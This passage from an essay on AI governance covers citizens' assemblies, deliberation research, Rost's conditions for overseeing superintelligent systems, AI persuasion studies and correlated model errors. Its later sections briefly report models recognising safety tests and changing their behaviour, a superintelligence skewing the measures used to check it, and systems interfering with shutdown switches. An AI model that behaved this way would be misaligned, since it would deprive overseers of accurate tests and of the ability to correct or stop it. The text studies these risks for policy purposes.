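| Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta and Stanford University | Deliberative poll |
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023 | 40 US residents | Baobao Zhang and the Center for New Democratic Processes | Eight days of discussion by video |
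| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people in each round, from dozens of countries | Collective Intelligence Project | Repeated online surveys |
| Citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents | EPFL, a technical university, and the University of Geneva | Discussion and joint proposals |

Anthropic's experiment came closest to changing an AI system. Participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them, and researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products but later added a principle on respecting disability rights from the experiment. Participants voted without discussing the rules,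 so the experiment measured their first reactions.

Meta had already tried a larger forum, in which 6,000 of its users discussed bullying in virtual worlds (Fortune, 2023). In the 2023 forum on AI, majorities in all four countries accepted that chatbots could use past conversations and behave like humans, as long as users knew about it. Meta could easily accept those answers. In 2025 Stanford organised a similar forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. It is harder for one company to slant the questions when there are several sponsors, but they share an interest in selling agents.

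No company organised either of the 40-person assemblies. The American one drew people from 21 states, according to Tech Policy Press' *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI*. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss one produced 20 proposals and that its organisers also surveyed 734 residents. In the Global Dialogues, respondents have tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them, but online surveys leave out the roughly one quarter of the world's people who have no internet access.

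The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly of September 2026 was a one-day meeting in Washington whose scheduled speakers ranged from Senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports that the audience included politicians, economists and technology experts. Despite its name, the meeting was not a citizens' assembly. It showed that critics of AI come from both American parties, but it could not show what the public thinks, because its organisers invited advocates. They had also paid for a poll that February, which asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. More than eight in ten favoured human oversight of AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).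 Few people would choose the alternative, and the question didn't cover what they would give up for oversight.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a company can make its procedures fairer but cannot authorise itself to govern the public. On this view, Anthropic's experiment was flawed because Anthropic decided whether to hold it, whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and a larger sample would not have fixed that.

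### Does discussion improve people's opinions?

People who take part in deliberative polls usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards, and many change their minds. In the first such poll, held in Britain in 1994, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend and reported the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to stay fell from 79% to 40%. Supporters of each party also warmed to the other by around 13 points on a 100-point scale.

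These are large effects, and people in a control group who stayed at home changed their views much less. But a change of view isn't necessarily an improvement. The people who ran the polls also did much of the research on them, and they designed the briefings that may have caused the changes.

Discussion without this preparation can make people more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes an experiment in which residents of liberal Boulder, Colorado, held discussions in small groups with one another, as did residents of conservative Colorado Springs. It found that the liberals moved left on climate change and the conservatives moved right. Each group's members had started on the same side, so most of the arguments they heard supported what they already thought. A stratified assembly avoids this by mixing its groups.

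Confident speakers are harder to deal with. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker watched groups of five discuss how to share out money. When women were a minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke for much less than their share of the time. A unanimity rule reduced the gap, because the men then needed every woman's agreement. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), by Fishkin and others, looked for similar problems in 21 deliberative polls and found that groups did not regularly become more extreme or drift towards the views of their more privileged members. All of those polls had moderators and balanced briefings. The Global Assembly's members faced larger inequalities, since some spoke to the group in their own language and others through an interpreter.

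### Why should anyone else accept the result?

The more an assembly changes its members' minds, the less their views resemble those of the public they came from. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont builds on this in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). If the members still agree with the public, their verdict adds little. If they disagree, the public has to defer to people it did not choose and cannot remove. A citizen cannot assume that the majority in the assembly shares her values, since she might have sided with the minority had she been there. Lafont calls this blind deference and thinks it is incompatible with self-government.

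Members of a citizens' assembly can agree almost unanimously on a proposal and still fail to convince many people who have not studied the subject. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia, Canada, spent most of a year studying voting systems and chose a new one by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters supported it, short of the 60% the government had required.

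Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren reply, in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012), that people cannot study every issue and always rely on somebody. A voter may reasonably trust an assembly as she trusts a consumer group that tests cars. She can check how the assembly's members were chosen, what evidence they heard and how their votes split, so her trust need not be blind. This is a good reason to listen to an assembly, but it gives less support for obeying one, because a car buyer can ignore the consumer group's advice.

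Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) gives a bolder answer, arguing that a lottery is democratic because everyone has an equal chance of selection, and that the public could authorise the whole system by a vote. Elected legislators, like assembly members, also change their minds after debates that most voters never hear. Lafont can reply that voters may vote legislators out. An equal chance also means little in a global assembly of 100, where each person's chance is about one in 82 million.

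Lafont's comparison with elected politicians works less well at the UN, where many delegates represent governments that citizens cannot remove but already have to defer to. John Dryzek, a political theorist who wrote the foreword to Curato and colleagues' evaluation, recommends comparing a global assembly with the few existing ways for citizens to take part in global governance, all of which he thinks are poor. By that standard, 100 people chosen by lot have some claim to speak, though not to make binding decisions.

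### Advising, setting the agenda and asking for a second vote

Lafont accepts assemblies that challenge officials or start a public debate. An assembly that only advises fits her view best, but officials can easily ignore it. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on a French climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but he later rejected several and his government weakened others.

An assembly that sets the agenda has more influence. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has picked subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to debate the recommendations and explain any refusal. An assembly with this power could make an AI authority vote on matters that its powerful members would rather avoid, such as whether companies may publish the weights of their best models, though the authority would still make the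 decision. The assembly's members should choose both the subject and the wording, since the experts who wrote the 2021 question had already settled part of the answer.

The third possibility is to let an assembly send a decision back. In classical Athens, any citizen could challenge a decree before a jury of several hundred people drawn by lot. The challenge suspended the decree until the trial, and the jury could annul it. In a milder version for AI, the assembly could only make the authority vote again.

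Whether a second vote helps depends on what changes in between. Under the six-vote rule in the earlier example, nine members approve an unsafe model 2.5% of the time. If they judged the model afresh and independently, they would approve it twice only 0.06% of the time, though the share of safe models they approved would fall from 73% to 53%. But if all nine had believed a misleading safety report the first time, they would believe it again. The assembly should therefore be able to demand a second report from an independent team before the new vote, but it should be able to send each decision back only once, since repeated requests would amount to a veto.

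None of these roles suits an emergency, because assemblies are slow. Nearly six months passed between the Global Assembly's first lottery and its last session. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that one assembly could set in advance the limits within which officials may act quickly, and another could review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. An assembly could also decide beforehand how many wrongly refused models are as bad as one wrongly approved model. The voting threshold for releasing a model depends heavily on that number, which no scientific panel can supply.

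## Overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers

A citizens' assembly can decide how bad it would be to approve a dangerous model, but someone still has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. The nine members in the earlier example did this fairly well because each was right 70% of the time. Suppose models became so hard to assess that each member was right only 55% of the time. If half of all submitted models were safe, the odds that a model was safe would be only about 6 to 1 even after a unanimous vote for release. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, release requires odds of at least 10 to 1, so even a unanimous vote could not justify it.

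Courts, inspectors and scientific panels would face the same difficulty, because they need to understand a system well enough to notice when something is wrong with it.

### Rost's six conditions

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He sets out six conditions that a governing body must meet and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them. He first applies each condition to an existing institution, then applies all six to an imaginary authority run by a superintelligent AI.

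| Condition | What it requires | Existing institution | What the superintelligent authority would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (the right to rule) | People can assess the reasons for decisions | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | New theory |
| Accountability | The body explains itself and can face penalties | Central banks | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the body or shut it down | Roman dictators | Technical progress |
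| Non-domination | People can contest the body's power over them | European Commission | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | The body acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better design |
| Resilience | The body's failure does not bring down the whole system | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better design |

Existing institutions meet these conditions imperfectly. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required written warnings and barred judges from treating the prediction as decisive. Using a secret method was tolerable because judges could still form their own view of a defendant. A Roman dictator held sweeping powers for at most six months, and other Romans could punish him for staying longer.

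Rost's imaginary authority would have binding power over a limited field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National governments would keep all other powers. They could suspend or dissolve the authority and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not depend on the AI being malicious.

He finds that the gap in ability itself causes failures on four conditions. Better design might fix two of these failures. Subsidiarity would erode because the AI would do most things better than national governments, which would keep handing it new tasks, especially in emergencies, but independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its mandate. Resilience would suffer because everything would depend on one system, but several AI systems could check one another.

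Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to secure. Rost, following Rawls, holds that citizens must be able to assess the reasons for the exercise of political power. Better research tools might reveal an AI's hidden reasoning, but seeing it would not help if it were too complex for any human to follow. People might instead judge the AI by its record, as the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority allows. But they would need a way to check that record, and a superintelligence could influence the measures they used.

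The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A kind superintelligence that nobody could stop would still dominate people. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution that gives someone this power, but a superintelligence's power would come from its own ability and would survive the reform.

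Today one of these checks can fail while the others still work. Legislators who cannot follow a central bank's reasoning can still see whether it met its inflation target, and can replace its leaders. People could follow a superintelligent authority's reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions only if they could evaluate the AI independently. If they lost that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together. The misleading safety report in the earlier example affected the nine voters in a similar way.

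### How much the argument proves

Rost's paper is a conceptual assessment. He considers the objection that a ruler nobody understands is bound to fail conditions drawn from democratic theory. He replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, so failure is not built into them. That is a fair answer, but a narrower circularity remains. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for ordinary checks to work, so those checks fail almost by definition. He usefully identifies which checks share this weakness, but he cannot tell us whether any AI will reach that point.

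He also tests each existing institution on only one condition, so these cases can't show that the six conditions normally fail separately. His companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), gives better evidence by rating six arrangements on all six conditions. For example, he rates the IAEA's nuclear inspections as strong on accountability but strained on corrigibility. He made the ratings alone and heads an institute devoted to the subject, so other analysts should rate the same arrangements.

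Most proposals for an AI authority would have people govern AI, whereas in Rost's imaginary case an AI governs people. The difference would shrink if officials came to depend on AI advice they could not check.

### AI against expert persuaders

Officials might also find such advice hard to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a human or an AI had tried to persuade them in a conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

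| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion, beyond the comparison group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

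The AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

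In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

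### What this means for delegates

Unlike paid survey participants, delegates usually know the subject, have instructions from their governments and hear from opponents. But knowledge gave participants only modest protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less informed ones. The experiments did not test debates in which each side had an AI, or face-to-face arguments between people who know each other.

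The researchers also told their AI systems to persuade, so the results don't show that a delegate who asks a chatbot to summarise a report will adopt the chatbot's opinion. The greater worry is an assistant that a company or government has built to persuade delegates.

Such an assistant could decide a close vote. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. Suppose releasing a model requires six of nine votes and five members are in favour. If the four opponents were as open to persuasion as the participants and each talked to an AI, at least one would change sides 93% of the time. With human persuaders, this would happen 67% to 81% of the time. Real delegates would probably be more stubborn, but the comparison suggests that skilled human lobbyists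 are already a serious problem when one vote is enough.

An authority could limit the length of submissions and have its staff check factual claims before delegates read them. It could also leave time between the last submission and the vote. The study doesn't show how much time would be enough, because its follow-up measurement of opinions came months later.

### AI on the authority's own staff

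The authority itself would also have good reasons to use AI. A small country's two delegates could use it to search thousands of pages of test results that they would never have time to read. Better translation would have helped the Global Assembly's members. AI systems can also make useful forecasts. In one earlier study, the combined forecasts of 12 models matched those of a tournament of about 900 people. An authority that refused these tools might fall even further behind the companies it regulated.

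But if scientists, ethicists and delegates all consulted the same few models, their committees could repeat the same mistake and appear to have agreed independently. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If the errors are of similar size, averaging three such forecasts reduces the squared error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds if the errors were independent.

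That correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would affect both errors in the same way. Spiro also found no clear sign that human forecasters on Metaculus had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, though the sample was too small to rule it out.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem with the correlation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people might also agree on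 them. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that any such finding depends on what one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

Shared errors would matter especially if the authority used one AI to test another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

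Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts were less like the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The sample was small, and the researchers work for a forecasting company. Using an applicant's model to assess that applicant would create the same conflict of interest as Google's mediation system, but the authority could avoid this by running openly published models on its own computers. The earlier calculation of shared error suggests that separately gathered evidence matters more than the number of suppliers.

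Delegates also need to see how the advisers split. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent 61% of the time. A delegate who treated every split as a failure would often reject good advice. Delegates could also trust unanimous advice too much, because advisers with similar training may all be wrong together.

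Finally, members should publish the reasons for their votes and defend them in person without an AI's help. A member could get an AI to write a convincing justification, but she would have trouble answering questions about an argument she did not understand. This rule has a drawback, because an AI's forecast may sometimes be better than any argument a human can give. A member who relied on such a forecast should say so and cite the model's forecasting record.

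### How people already govern specialists

The opposing view is that institutions have never needed to match the expertise of the specialists they govern. Surgeons used anaesthetics long before anyone understood how they worked. Drug regulators ask for trials and can approve a drug without a full explanation of how it works. Courts hear rival experts, who have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a motive to use its own knowledge to prevent harm, even if no judge could have designed its product.

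Rost's companion paper gives this view some support. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, which it has the power to recall. Rost found the FDA's system under strain on only one of his six conditions, while AI companies' voluntary commitments were strained or failing on all six. He points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal design. Britain's AI Security Institute fails on corrigibility because it has no legal power to block a release, but Parliament could grant it that power however capable the models became. Rost admits that his six cases cannot separate the effects of weak institutions from those of capable AI.

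The analogy is weakest for testing, because a drug behaves the same way whether or not a regulator is watching. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and he warns that models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. The FDA's record offers little reassurance here, because most of the devices do one narrow task and none uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

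Competing AI experts might share the same errors. If they disagreed, Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the one making the most claims could win, whether or not the claims were true. The judges would need fact-checkers with their own evidence. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability may do little to prevent a pandemic that could cost far more. A recall cannot retrieve a model whose weights are already public.

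Some checks would still work even if nobody understood the model. A shutdown switch would work as long as the system could not interfere with it. Inspectors can also count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. An authority that no longer trusted its tests could therefore cap the computing power used in training, and raise the cap only as the tests improved. The cap would delay some useful models, and it would fail if developers learned to build dangerous ones with little computing power.
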